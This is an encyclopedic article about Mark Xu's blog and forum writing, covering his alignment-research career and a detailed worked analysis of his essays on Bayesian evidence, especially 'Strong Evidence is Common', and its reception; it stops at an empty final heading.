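# Mark Xu's blog: essays on evidence, reasoning and AI alignment

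## The blog, its author and its links to LessWrong

Mark Xu researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and writes a personal blog at markxu.com. Its essays cover evidence, probability, everyday decisions and the theory of alignment. Many also appear on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Xu's best-known piece, "Strong Evidence is Common" (2021), has fewer than 300 words and came first in LessWrong's vote on that year's posts.

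### Career

Xu did early alignment research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. In the preface to a post on goal-directedness, Xu credits Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, with "mentorship and guidance". Hubinger worked mainly on inner alignment, the question of whether a model ends up pursuing the goal that its training rewarded. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger had invited anyone who wanted to work on the problem to get in touch by email. Xu and Hubinger wrote "Open Problems in Myopia" together, and Xu's "Transparency Trichotomy" starts from Hubinger's scheme for understanding what a model computes. Hubinger announced a move to the AI company Anthropic in January 2023.

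By then Xu had been at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for more than a year. ARC is a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and it looks for alignment methods that would keep working however large machine-learning systems become. When ARC advertised for staff in December 2021, Christiano and Xu were its only researchers, and it hoped to hire one or two more. An undated entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki also lists Jacob Hilton. In a forum comment from around October 2024, Xu described the day job as trying to get "benign generalization" out of machine learning, which means getting models to keep behaving well in situations unlike their training.

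Xu seems to have since left ARC. On 20 September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer). Xu was not among them, though the list would leave out anyone with a part-time or outside role. Xu's LessWrong profile used to mention alignment research at ARC, but by 24 April 2026 that line was gone and only a pointer to the blog remained. It is unclear when Xu left or what position Xu took next.

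### What is on the blog

Xu prints a word count under every title, and most of the counts are low. The figures here come from a copy of the blog's index that preserves ten entries from around early 2021. The copy's ownership is unconfirmed. In the shortest entry, which has 16 words, Xu announces an RSS feed (which lets a reader's software pick up new posts) after several people asked for one. "Seriously, the Map is Not the Territory", on the difference between reality and one's model of it, has 243 words.

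Three more essays are between 642 and 653 words long. "Revenge of the Prediction Market" is about markets where people bet on future events, so that the prices serve as forecasts. "Maslow First and the World Second" discusses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. "How Simulacra Levels Increase" is about a scale, popular on LessWrong, for how far people's statements have moved from describing the world towards managing what others think.

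The three alignment posts on the same index are longer, at 1,408 to 2,405 words. They average about 1,960 words, roughly four times the average of the five general essays. The longest post of all, at 3,166 words, is the first of the "Intermittent Distillations", a series in which Xu summarises other people's research. Xu calls the series "my low-budget version of Rohin's Alignment Newsletter", after the digest by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The first instalment opens with a paper by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador on what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains.

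The site also has a page of recommended products. In a comment on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Xu conceded that the list "lacks justifications" and offered to answer questions about any item.

### Traffic between the blog and the forums

Posts move in both directions between the blog and forums. A general essay usually starts on the blog and is then shared on a forum as a linkpost, a forum post that links to a page elsewhere and often includes its full text. Xu's EA Forum post of "Strong Evidence is Common", for example, opens with a link to the blog, followed by the whole essay. Three of the comments under that post reproduce arguments that readers had been having on Facebook.

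Xu took the core of the essay from the middle of an older, longer piece on the blog, "Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule".

Technical posts went the other way, from the AI Alignment Forum to the blog. The forum is a site for technical alignment research with close links to LessWrong. "Transparency Trichotomy", "Open Problems in Myopia" and the post on goal-directedness all appeared there first, and Xu's blog copies carry a standard warning that they "may contain more technical jargon than usual". The warning suggests that Xu expected some readers to come for the general essays and perhaps not follow alignment research.

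Xu's list of LessWrong posts held 20 posts in May 2025, the first from 27 April 2021 and the last from 13 September 2024. It held the same 20 on 24 April 2026, so Xu had added no new post to it for 19 months. The list would not include any essay published only on the blog.

| Where the post leads | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's blog | 2 | "Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think", "If you weren't such an idiot..." |
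| ARC's own site | 3 | "Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment", "Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks" |
| A Google document | 1 | ARC's first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge |
| No outside link | 14 | "An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction", "Less Realistic Tales of Doom" |

Thirteen of the 20 posts are from 2021, three from 2022, one from 2023 and three from 2024. Eleven came out before ARC's first announcements in December 2021, at almost two a month. Once Xu was at ARC, the forum account was used mostly for ARC's work. Of the other nine posts, seven are ARC's research, contests or job notices, and only "How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective" and "If you weren't such an idiot..." are Xu's own in the way the earlier essays were.

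The list is partial, and two in 20 is a poor estimate of how much of Xu's forum writing started on the blog. "Strong Evidence is Common" and the work with Hubinger on myopia are too early for the list. It also omits Xu's question to the forum, "What posts do you want written?", which appears on LessWrong's page of posts about the site itself. A post without a link may still have reached the blog, since Xu used to copy technical posts there afterwards.

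The list also leaves out comments and short notes, where Xu was expressing many opinions by 2024. In a note from around October that year, Xu suggested that too many safety researchers were choosing Anthropic over Google DeepMind. Xu argued that DeepMind owns its computers and might well build the most capable models, while Anthropic rents its computers and could lose access to them. Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work, which could attract people whether or not they would do the most good there, though Xu granted that the same culture might make research at Anthropic more productive.

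Xu thought it mattered more whether someone worked at any company that trains the largest models or at an outside organisation. Xu warned that after a serious AI accident, the public might see safety staff at such companies as "corrupted", much as climate activists might see someone who had joined an oil company to cut its emissions. Xu added in an edit that this was a prediction about public opinion, not Xu's own view of those researchers.

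While at ARC, Xu gave practical advice in comments on the EA Forum. Xu describes a fairly good candidate for alignment research as someone with a technical degree who is new to the subject and could produce a decent proposal after spending about 30 hours on ARC's first report, with ten hours each for reading it, clearing up confusions and working on an idea.

### Karma, curation and the Annual Review

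Much of the evidence on how readers received the essays consists of scores and rankings, so it helps to know how the forums produce them.

Karma is the basic score for posts and comments, which readers vote up or down. The votes also count towards the writer's total, a rule that *User:John Maxwell IV/FAQ* described for the old LessWrong site. The EA Forum's guide compares karma to "likes" on other platforms and explains that posts with more upvotes stay at the top of the front page for longer. Early upvotes can therefore lead to more, because more people see the post and can vote on it.

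LessWrong gives established users heavier votes, so a score of 100 can come from far fewer than 100 people. When the EA Forum adopted LessWrong's software, it announced that an ordinary vote from a user with 25,000 karma or more would be worth three points. Scores on Xu's list range from 13, for a post on anthropic reasoning and evolution, to 230, for ARC's first technical report. "If you weren't such an idiot..." has 176 points and 76 comments. These scores measure approval among regular users and are weak evidence that an argument is sound.

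LessWrong's moderators curate posts by choosing them for wider display. Curation reflects a few people's judgement of which posts deserve more readers.

The Annual Review comes later and asks for more effort. Each December, as *The 2023 LessWrong Review* explains, users look back to decide which posts have stood the test of time. They consider only posts that are at least a year old. LessWrong's outline of the process sets out the usual format:

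1. For two weeks users cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two of them to go on.
2. For four weeks users write reviews and debate the posts. A post without a single written review drops out.
3. For two weeks users vote on what remains, by quadratic voting.

Under quadratic voting, the share of a voter's allotment that a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength, so a vote twice as strong uses about four times as much. This lets people show how strongly they feel while discouraging them from putting everything into one favourite. People can also enter posts from elsewhere on the internet, including blog essays, through a tool that imports them as linkposts.

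The Review is a better test than karma because users vote after the excitement of the first week has passed, and someone must have written an assessment of the essay. The voters still come from one community with shared tastes. First place is good evidence that LessWrong's users found "Strong Evidence is Common" valuable, but checking whether its argument holds requires arithmetic.

### Bayes' rule in odds, and bits of evidence

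Most of that arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the theorem for calculating how much an observation should change the probability of a claim. In *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu calls it "a description of perfection that I perpetually attempt to approximate" and recommends thinking of it in ratios.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4:1, and 20% is 1:4. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the number of times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

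posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The usual version of the rule is P(claim | observation) = P(observation | claim) × P(claim) / P(observation), where the bar means "given". Dividing this by the corresponding expression for the claim being false cancels P(observation), which is often the hardest term to estimate, and gives the line above.

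Xu calls the likelihood ratio the "odds ratio", which makes some sense because the ratio equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. The name can mislead readers who know statistics, where an odds ratio usually compares the odds of an outcome in two groups.

Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses a screening test for an invented disease as an example. About 20% of the patients have the disease. The test strip turns black for 90% of those who are ill and 30% of those who are not. How likely is a patient with a black strip to be ill?

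The prior odds of illness are 20:80, or 1:4, and the likelihood ratio for a black strip is 90:30, or 3:1. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 100 patients, 20 are ill and 18 of them get a black strip, while 80 are well and 24 of them get one, so 18 of the 42 patients with black strips are ill. Although the test is right about most patients, a patient with a black strip is still more likely to be well than ill because so few were ill to begin with.

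Very large likelihood ratios are easier to handle in bits, because bits are added rather than multiplied. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 8:1 is three bits and 1,024:1 is ten. A ratio of r:1 is log₂ r bits, so the black strip provides about 1.6 bits. The table shows the probability after different amounts of evidence for a claim that began at even odds and for one that began at 1:1,000.

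| Bits | Likelihood ratio | From even odds | From 1:1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32:1 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024:1 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 15 | 32,768:1 | 99.997% | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,576:1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Ten bits of evidence make a claim that starts at even odds nearly certain, but a claim that starts at a thousand to one against only reaches about even odds. Another five bits raise the second claim's probability to 97%.

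Adding bits is safe only if each new piece of evidence is judged given the earlier evidence, which is called conditioning. Suppose the patient takes a second strip and it also turns black. If the strips err independently, the odds go from 3:4 to 9:4, and the probability of illness rises to 69%. But if the false alarms come from something lasting in a healthy patient's saliva, a healthy person whose first strip turned black will nearly always turn the second one black too, as will someone who is ill. Given the first result, the second then has a likelihood ratio close to 1:1, and the probability stays at about 43%.

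## "Strong Evidence is Common": the argument and its reception

Xu (2021) argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people often receive far stronger evidence than they realise, even in small talk. Most of the argument rests on one example. Xu posted the essay on LessWrong on 13 March 2021.

### The name and the driver's licence

Someone once asked Xu's name, and Xu answered "Mark Xu". Xu guesses that the person would then have happily accepted a bet, at 20:1 odds, that Xu's driver's licence said "Mark Xu". Before the answer, the odds that a given person has that name were "generously" 1:1,000,000. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio:

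(20/1) ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 20,000,000

Two words therefore provided about 24 bits of evidence.

Xu gives three more examples without numbers. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is "tremendous" evidence about the capital. Someone saying they can juggle is "massive" evidence that they can, and the output of Mathematica, a mathematics program, is "enormous" evidence about the value of an expression.

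Xu concludes that working through Bayes' rule explicitly might bias people towards middling values. In the longer essay from which the text was taken, Xu says this is because, when calculating explicitly, Xu tended to choose likelihood ratios between 1:100 and 100:1. A listener with that habit would raise the odds from 1:1,000,000 to at most 1:10,000, and would still be almost certain that Xu had some other name. Nobody makes this mistake about names, but on an unfamiliar question the result might not look absurd enough for people to notice the mistake.

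### Where the 24 bits come from

Some readers distrusted the argument. In a Facebook discussion copied under Xu's EA Forum post, Duncan Sabien called the essay "not a clean argument" and denied that Xu's word alone could provide 24 bits. Sabien feared that such a precise figure would intimidate readers who knew less about the subject, but later apologised for not having had time to be clearer and more constructive. Rob Bensinger asked whether a prior and a posterior weren't already enough to determine the strength of the evidence. Ronny Fernandez asked Sabien which of the two numbers was wrong. That question is hard to answer, because anyone who agrees that the name is rare and that the listener is right to believe it has to accept a very large likelihood ratio.

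Several readers thought the posterior was too high. The licence might include a middle name or say "Marc", and many people with East Asian birth names use an English first name informally. Suppose only half of those who introduce themselves as Mark Xu have exactly that name on their licence. The posterior odds are then 1:1, and the answer still provides about 20 bits. *On Evidence*, a blog essay from about 2024, argues that strangers lie about their names more often than odds of 20:1 imply. If one in ten lies, the odds are 9:1 and the answer provides just over 23 bits. These corrections make little difference to the total because nearly all of the bits come from the rarity of the name.

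Suppose a source is right 95% of the time, however many answers are possible. Suppose also that all the answers are equally likely beforehand and that the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. With N possible answers, the likelihood ratio for the answer it gives is 0.95 ÷ (0.05/(N − 1)), or 19 × (N − 1).

| Possible answers | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Final probability |
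|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1:1 | 19:1 | 4.2 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1:999 | about 19,000:1 | 14.2 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 1:999,999 | about 19,000,000:1 | 24.2 | 95% |

The listener ends up 95% confident every time. A mistaken source would rarely give one particular wrong answer out of a million, so hearing that answer is very strong evidence for it, but the listener still can't be surer of the answer than of the source. Xu's 24 bits measure how far the listener's belief moved, and most of that movement comes from how improbable the name was to begin with.

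Ordinary messages can carry this much information. One LessWrong reader noted that "Mark Xu" takes up 49 bits in ASCII, a standard computer encoding of text, and another cited an estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second. These figures are only upper limits on the evidence a message provides, since a false name takes up as much space as a true one.

### Traders and calibration tests

Xu then applies the idea to two questions people might ask about themselves. The first starts from the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information, so the market is hard to beat. Xu supposes that only the top 1% of traders profit. To be 50% sure of belonging to that group, Xu writes, "you only need 200:1 evidence", which might be easy to get.

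The prior odds are 1:99, so evidence of 99:1 is enough for 50%, and 200:1 gives about 67%. Xu's requirement is twice as strict as it needs to be. (One reader also objected that anyone can make money by buying an index fund. Xu presumably meant returns above the market's.)

Such evidence may not be easy to get. Joe Collman, a LessWrong commenter, observed that in Xu's examples a trusted source reports an unlikely result, and saw little reason to expect strong evidence in other cases. For example, no trusted source reports who the best traders are, and a trader's returns reflect both skill and luck.

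Suppose the top 1% of traders each have a 50% chance of finishing a given year in the top 10%, and everyone else has a 10% chance. One such year has a likelihood ratio of 5:1 and raises the probability that a trader belongs to the top 1% from 1% to about 5%. Three in a row give a ratio of 125:1 and a probability of 56%, but only if the years are independent. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, argued in the discussion under Xu's post that they are not, because markets stay in one regime for long periods and a strategy that does well one year is quite likely to be average the next. Beri added that studies of hedge fund managers have found no correlation between five-year performance and performance in the following year. If that is right, even a good five-year record is weak evidence of lasting skill.

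Two LessWrong readers defended Xu. One thought the point was that people could become confident before spending much time or money on trading, if they had other strong evidence that correlates with success in the market. The other asked how much it was worth to reach the top 50 on Metaculus, a forecasting site, in about six months. One commenter answered that it was probably not worth much, because millions of people could do better at an unpaid contest if they tried, and many of them put their effort into something lucrative, such as the stock market.

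The other reply is a comment on *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay. It distinguishes the chance that someone can beat the market from how hard it would be for someone with that ability to discover it. Because the chance is low, people may assume that the evidence must be hard to find. This is a fair warning, but the hedge fund studies suggest that the evidence is hard to find as well.

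The second application holds up better. Xu says most people are overconfident but 12% are not, and that it takes only 50:1 evidence to conclude that you are much less overconfident than average. From prior odds of 12:88, 50:1 evidence raises the probability to about 87%, and 8:1 would be enough to pass 50%. Xu suggests the evidence might come from an hour or so of calibration training, in which people answer questions, state how sure they are, and check how often they were right at each level of confidence.

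Suppose someone answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 54 right. That result is about 77 times more probable for a well-calibrated person than for someone who is right only 75% of the time when claiming 90%. But it is less than twice as probable as for someone who is right 85% of the time. An hour's test can therefore rule out gross overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. The test is this effective because it has an answer key, the trusted source that traders lack. The result may not carry over from quiz questions to judgements about one's own career or relationships.

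### From likely to nearly certain

Much of the LessWrong discussion was about how far strong evidence can shift a belief. A commenter named Donald gave an extreme case in which a friend builds a robot that tosses coins and sends a one-megabyte file said to contain the results. The file records 8 million tosses, so the prior probability of that exact sequence was 1 in 2^8,000,000. After reading the file, the recipient can reasonably raise that probability to between 1% and 99%, depending on how honest and competent the friend is.

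Nothing could bring the chance of error down to 1 in 2^8,000,000. The friend's code might have swapped heads and tails or reversed the order, and even aliens tampering with the robot would be vastly more probable than that. Donald concluded that it is common to go from extremely unlikely to quite likely, but much harder to go from quite likely to almost perfectly certain.

Marcello Herreshoff made a similar point on Facebook with Xu's example. Suppose one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence. Then inspecting a licence, however carefully, can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure that they are talking to Mark Xu, because the real Xu and the impostor would show the same document. The maximum confidence anyone can reach depends on how closely the available observations track the truth.

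Collman thought it was also hard to return to a tiny probability. If someone says their name is Mortimer Q. Snodgrass and then says they were joking, the chance that it really is Snodgrass might be 1%, far higher than it was at first. Another commenter replied that ordinary updating can undo an earlier update. Wet pavement suggests rain until one learns that the sprinkler was on. Collman answered that the correction can be no stronger than one's confidence in it. People might be 20 or 40 bits sure that they understood the second observation, which is far too few to cancel 8 million.

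This limit barely weakens the essay, since Xu never claims near-certainty. The name example stops at 20:1. Herreshoff thought the trading example involved reaching very high certainty, but Xu asks only for 50%. Herreshoff's limit still helps explain why the example fails, because returns track skill so loosely that the limit may be below 50%.

Another commenter objected that strong evidence rarely repeats. Hearing Xu say "my name is Mark" to one person might be worth 20,000:1, but hearing him say it again to someone else is worth 10:1 at most, because a person using a false name would probably use it both times. Together they come to at most 200,000:1. Treating them as independent, the double-counting error Xu had warned about in the earlier essay, would give 400 million:1. According to Beri, people become underconfident by rounding strong evidence down to reasonable-looking odds, and overconfident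 by adding up many small pieces of evidence while ignoring the correlations between them.

### Suspicious bets and "fishy" evidence

Several readers said they would refuse the bet in Xu's example, because people don't normally offer to bet on their own names. Suppose that, before anyone mentions a bet, the odds are 20:1 that a person's licence shows the name they gave, and that people whose licence shows a different name are 20 times as likely to propose a bet. A proposal would then lower the odds to even.

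One reader replied that taking every thought experiment so literally gets tiresome, and another suggested a phone number or a wifi password as a cleaner example. The worry does matter outside the example, though, because on many real questions other people influence what evidence a person sees, and some of them want to mislead. One commenter also counted a person's own biases, such as the wish to believe that one is well calibrated, as an adversary.

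A reader on the EA Forum explained the difference using the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are unlikely and claims that are "fishy". An observation is fishy when it would be likely under some other explanation that is not wildly improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but someone who deals a random-looking order has no reason to doubt their eyes or the shuffle. If the cards come out in perfect order, they should doubt the shuffle. Even if only one deck in a million is left unshuffled in perfect order, that explanation is still about 10^62 times more probable than chance.

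The same reader said they would have been suspicious if Xu had answered "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Suppose one person in 100 gives a false name, and one in 1,000 of those picks Lee Kuan Yew. The answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 100,000:1, so with the same prior of 1:1,000,000, the posterior odds that the name is real are about 1:10.

*On Evidence* asks why people believe a stranger who gives their name but not a friend who reports an alien spaceship in the garden, and suggests that the mainstream scientific view may decide which claims get a hearing. Fishiness is a simpler explanation. If one person in 100,000 would report a spaceship through error, illness or mischief, a report provides at most 100,000:1 evidence for one. The prior for a spaceship is probably also much lower than for a name. Fernandez made this point on Facebook, saying that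 truly extraordinary claims, as opposed to ones that merely sound weird, usually have priors far below one in a million.

### Questions that people argue about

The objection that most limits the essay's practical value is that strong evidence may be rare for the questions people need to think hard about. One LessWrong commenter liked the name example but doubted that it should change anything in the situations where they think about Bayes' rule. They argued that questions with easy answers are rarely worth much thought, and that if someone disagrees with you, that is weak evidence that no strong evidence exists. Another reader listed questions from their own life that lacked strong evidence, including whether they work better on a certain medication and whether they would do more good by building a research field than by doing technical research. The reader acknowledged that this was partly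 a selection effect, because a question stops being interesting once strong evidence has settled it.

Xu had conceded in the earlier essay that staying between 1:100 and 100:1 might be a good strategy, since anyone confused enough to calculate explicitly probably doesn't have strong evidence. The short version omits this, so its warning about middling values sounds more general than it was. The advice to look for decisive evidence before weighing weak evidence is still useful. Collman, who rejected the trading example, agreed that an occasional reminder to look was probably worthwhile.

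*Weak Evidence is Common* parodies the essay, copying its structure to argue the opposite. Asked "Are you evil?", the narrator says no. The prior odds that a person is evil are "realistically" 1:10, and after the denial they are still above 1:20, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of less than 2:1, or roughly one bit. The other examples are a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, a person saying they are not gay, and ChatGPT approving a complicated technical claim. The parody also reuses Xu's 12% figure, correctly stating that reaching even odds takes evidence of about 8:1, and remarks that simply asking people whether they are overconfident won't provide that evidence.

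Commenters on *Weak Evidence is Common* answered that its title and *Strong Evidence is Common* can both be true. People encounter so much evidence that strong evidence can turn up many times a day and still be a small share of the total. The same observation can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. For example, hearing someone say "no" is weak evidence about whether they are evil but strong evidence about whether they know English.

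The parody ends seriously, conceding most of Xu's point. Strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and priors are tiny, as with names, capital cities, uncommon skills and the values of mathematical expressions, but weak evidence is common when the source is likely to lie or be stupid, especially on yes-or-no questions. As the earlier table shows, a source that is right 95% of the time provides about four bits of evidence on a yes-or-no question and 24 when there are a million possible answers. Whether someone is a top trader is a yes-or-no question, and the source is right much less than 95% of the time.

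### Votes, the prize and later uses

On LessWrong the essay has 284 points, 52 comments and four reviews. A moderator curated it and said their worldview had changed when they noticed how often they could quickly get substantial evidence on an important question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, added the corollary that "most beliefs worth having are extreme".

Readers also argued about the corollary. One replied that most extreme beliefs are false, and that people shouldn't favour a view because it departs from the consensus. Another pointed out that "extreme" can mean either held with very high confidence or far from what most people think, and a third took Yudkowsky to mean high confidence. On that reading, the corollary fits Xu's examples. The belief that there is a chair underneath you is extreme in this sense, although one commenter noted that few people would think of it as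 a belief at all.

The essay won the Annual Review of 2021 posts. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted and that 149 of the 452 nominated posts received at least one review. Support for the essay was more broad than intense. Only one person voted against it, but just four gave it the top score of nine, fewer than gave nines to Anna Salamon's post on reputation, which came second, or to ARC's first technical report, which came fourth. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* placed only Xu's and Salamon's posts in the top tier, with $800 each. Xu received $1,000 in total, including a share of the prize for ARC's report.

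The reviews on LessWrong help explain what voters valued. The person who had curated the essay gave it a nine, saying they had long been nervous about odds beyond 100:1 and the name example had shown them how ordinary such odds are. Another reviewer called the idea important but underappreciated, since they had seen only one reference to the essay and had never heard it mentioned in conversation.

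A third reviewer applied the essay to anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists to observe it. The reviewer wrote that if someone claims trillion-to-one evidence of this kind, it might still be reasonable to reject the conclusion because of what one sees in the world. The reviewer withdrew this argument three and a half years later, probably around the middle of 2026. Trillion-to-one evidence should almost never appear on both sides of a question, so the right response is to suspect that at least one piece is wrong or misread, rather than let them cancel out. The arithmetic supports the retraction, because the chance of meeting genuine trillion-to-one evidence against a true claim is at most one in a trillion, and mistakes in reasoning are far more common than that.

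## Essays on updating, sampling and everyday decisions

The first and third lessons of "Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule", an essay that "Strong Evidence is Common" draws on, are about two mistakes: updating only one belief when an observation bears on two, and counting the same evidence twice.

### Splitting a surprise between two beliefs

When someone who thinks they write well struggles with an essay, the struggle is evidence both that the essay is harder than expected and that the writer is worse than they thought. Xu's habit was to draw only the first conclusion. Xu says that both beliefs should change, and that the less certain one should change more.

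In a simple model, the result depends on the writer's skill minus the essay's difficulty, and the writer's uncertainty about each follows a bell curve. A surprising result then changes the writer's estimate of each in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. If the standard deviation for difficulty is three times that for skill, the change in the difficulty estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the surprise and the change in the skill estimate for one-tenth.

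After one bad essay, it is easy to ignore the tenth of the surprise that is due to the writer's skill. But the skill stays the same across essays, while each essay has its own difficulty. If nine essays in a row go equally badly, and their difficulties are unrelated, half of the average surprise is due to the writer's skill. A writer who blames each essay in turn will never notice this. Xu illustrates the point with a saying that someone who finds a bad smell everywhere they go should check their own shoes.

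Xu also discusses Yudkowsky's remark that if a program did something impressive in 1974, the task must have had an easy solution, since AI was not amazingly good then. Xu mostly agrees but adds that the result also shows AI in 1974 to have been slightly better than people thought, though an update that small may not be worth making. Xu's rule that all evidence gives information about every parameter in one's model is too strong. A writer who has a bad day's writing learns nothing from it about whether the coin in their pocket is fair. The rule holds for beliefs that helped to predict the observation, as beliefs about the skill of AI and the difficulty of the task did here.

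### Jane and the siblings

The third lesson comes from a story Xu once read, about someone Xu calls Jane who wanted to know whether two people were courting. She saw them go to a museum and have dinner together. Jane put the prior odds at 1:20 and gave each outing a likelihood ratio of 10:1:

1/20 × 10 × 10 = 100/20 = 5/1

That is a probability of about 83%, but the two people turned out to be siblings.

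Xu points out that being wrong doesn't prove Jane reasoned badly, since conclusions held at 5:1 odds should be wrong one time in six. Her error was in the second ratio, where she used the ratio for dinner on its own instead of the ratio for dinner given that the pair had already gone to a museum. The museum visit shows that the two people have some kind of relationship, which most pairs of people don't. Dinner then shows only that they eat together, as people in many relationships do. In Xu's words, Jane was "finding out" about the relationship a second time.

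Xu doesn't say how much smaller the second ratio should be, so the numbers in this example are only an illustration. Of 2,100 pairs of people, 100 are courting, 400 are relatives or friends, and 1,600 have no relationship. Among courting pairs, 40% visit a museum together and 80% have dinner together. Relatives and friends do each half as often, and the remaining pairs do neither. Within each group, going to the museum makes dinner neither more nor less likely.

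| | Courting | Relatives or friends | No relationship | Odds of courting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 1:20 |
| Went to a museum | 40 | 80 | 0 | 1:2 |
| Went to a museum and had dinner | 32 | 32 | 0 | 1:1 |

Jane's separate estimates are both correct in this population. Among pairs who aren't courting, 4% visit a museum together and 8% have dinner together, so each outing on its own has a ratio of 10:1. But once Jane knows about the museum, dinner has a ratio of only 2:1, and the probability of courtship is 50%. Together the outings have a ratio of 20:1, while Jane counted 100:1. She would get the same answer by starting with dinner, because the museum visit would then have the 2:1 ratio.

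Xu warns that pieces of evidence that are each surprising alone will probably be much less surprising together. This is a good rule when the pieces have a common cause, as the outings did. In other cases, conditioning on one piece makes another stronger. Suppose two switches control the same lamp, so that flipping either one turns it on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of one is no evidence of whether the lamp is on, but someone who knows the wiring can tell from both positions.

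### Why the first sample is worth the most

Conditioning also explains another short essay, "The First Sample Gives the Most Information". Xu credits the idea to Ben Pace, who talked about it on the *Bayesian Conspiracy* podcast. Pace attributed it to the book *How to Measure Anything*, but Xu didn't find it stated explicitly in what seemed to be the relevant passage.

Xu asks the reader for a range that is 90% likely to contain the weight of a "wazlot", an invented object. Most people wouldn't know where to start. If they then learn that one randomly chosen wazlot weighs 142 grams, they can make a decent guess, because things that sometimes weigh 142 grams don't usually weigh as much as 12 suns. Examples help with abstract ideas in a similar way, as when mentioning money makes the vague word "resources" clearer.

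Xu argues that when samples are independent and come from the same distribution, the first must provide the most information on average because it makes the second more predictable. More exactly, the samples have to be independent given the unknown quantity. If they were independent in every sense, the first would not help predict the second.

One example is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Information theory also uses bits, but here they measure how much uncertainty about the bias falls on average, not a change in the odds of one claim. A toss that is equally likely to be heads or tails has one bit of uncertainty, and a more predictable toss has less. Some of this uncertainty is noise that would remain even if one knew the bias exactly, and the rest is how much one can expect to learn about the bias from the toss.

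If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the noise averages 0.72 bits per toss. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so its uncertainty is 1 bit, and it provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the bias. After one head, the chance of another is two-thirds, and the uncertainty about the second toss falls to 0.92 bits.

| Toss | Uncertainty about the result | Noise | Information about the bias |
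|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

The proof for other cases has the same two steps. Earlier samples cannot raise the average uncertainty about the next one, and the noise stays the same because the samples are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed. So the expected information from a later sample is never more than from the first.

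The first coin toss provides less information than the second and third combined. It provides 59% of the information from the first two tosses, whereas one reader guessed that asking for one example is about 80% as productive as asking for two. This share is higher when people start out knowing less. Suppose someone's guess about the typical weight of a wazlot has a standard deviation of ten orders of magnitude, while individual wazlots differ from the typical weight by only about 25%. The first weighing then provides about 6.6 bits and the second only 0.5, so one sample provides 93% of the information from two.

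These figures are averages, and a particular later sample can be more informative than the first. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the tail changes beliefs about the bias by 0.38 bits, compared with 0.28 for the head. Another commenter added that understanding can lag behind information. A learner might understand the first five examples of something only after seeing the sixth.

Readers also suggested practical uses. Watching one or two people use software can reveal most of what a test on 1,000 people would, and cooks learn to taste as they go. Another reader noticed that the first claim in a misleading article is usually wrong, so checking it is a good way to judge the rest.

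### What one sample leaves out

The strongest objection in the comments was that one sample gives almost no information about spread. Someone who knew nothing about wealth and met one middle-class person would learn roughly how much money people have, but not that some are destitute and others are billionaires. Xu had briefly conceded that someone who has seen one wazlot still can't guess very well how wide the range should be.

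The second sample can be far more useful than the first for estimating spread. Suppose the weights of wazlots follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 gram or 100 grams, and whose mean could be almost anything. A first wazlot of 142 grams is about equally probable under either standard deviation, so it provides no evidence about the spread. If the second weighs 143 grams, so close a match is about 78 times as probable under the smaller standard deviation, whose probability rises from 50% to 99%.

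This doesn't contradict the proof, because the samples aren't independent given the standard deviation alone, as the proof requires. Even if someone knows the standard deviation, the first weight still helps them predict the second by showing roughly where the mean is. The samples are independent given both the mean and the standard deviation, and the first sample does provide the most information about the two together.

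Guessing the scale from one sample can also go wrong when the range is enormous. A commenter pointed out that wires can be nanometres or kilometres long, and computer programs can run for milliseconds or weeks.

Xu adds that an example from a friend is often better than a random one. A friend asked to name a snack will probably choose something typical, such as potato chips. Typical examples help locate the middle of a category but make its spread even harder to see. One reader warned that the friend's idea of what is typical may be unusual.

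### How dishonest speech builds up

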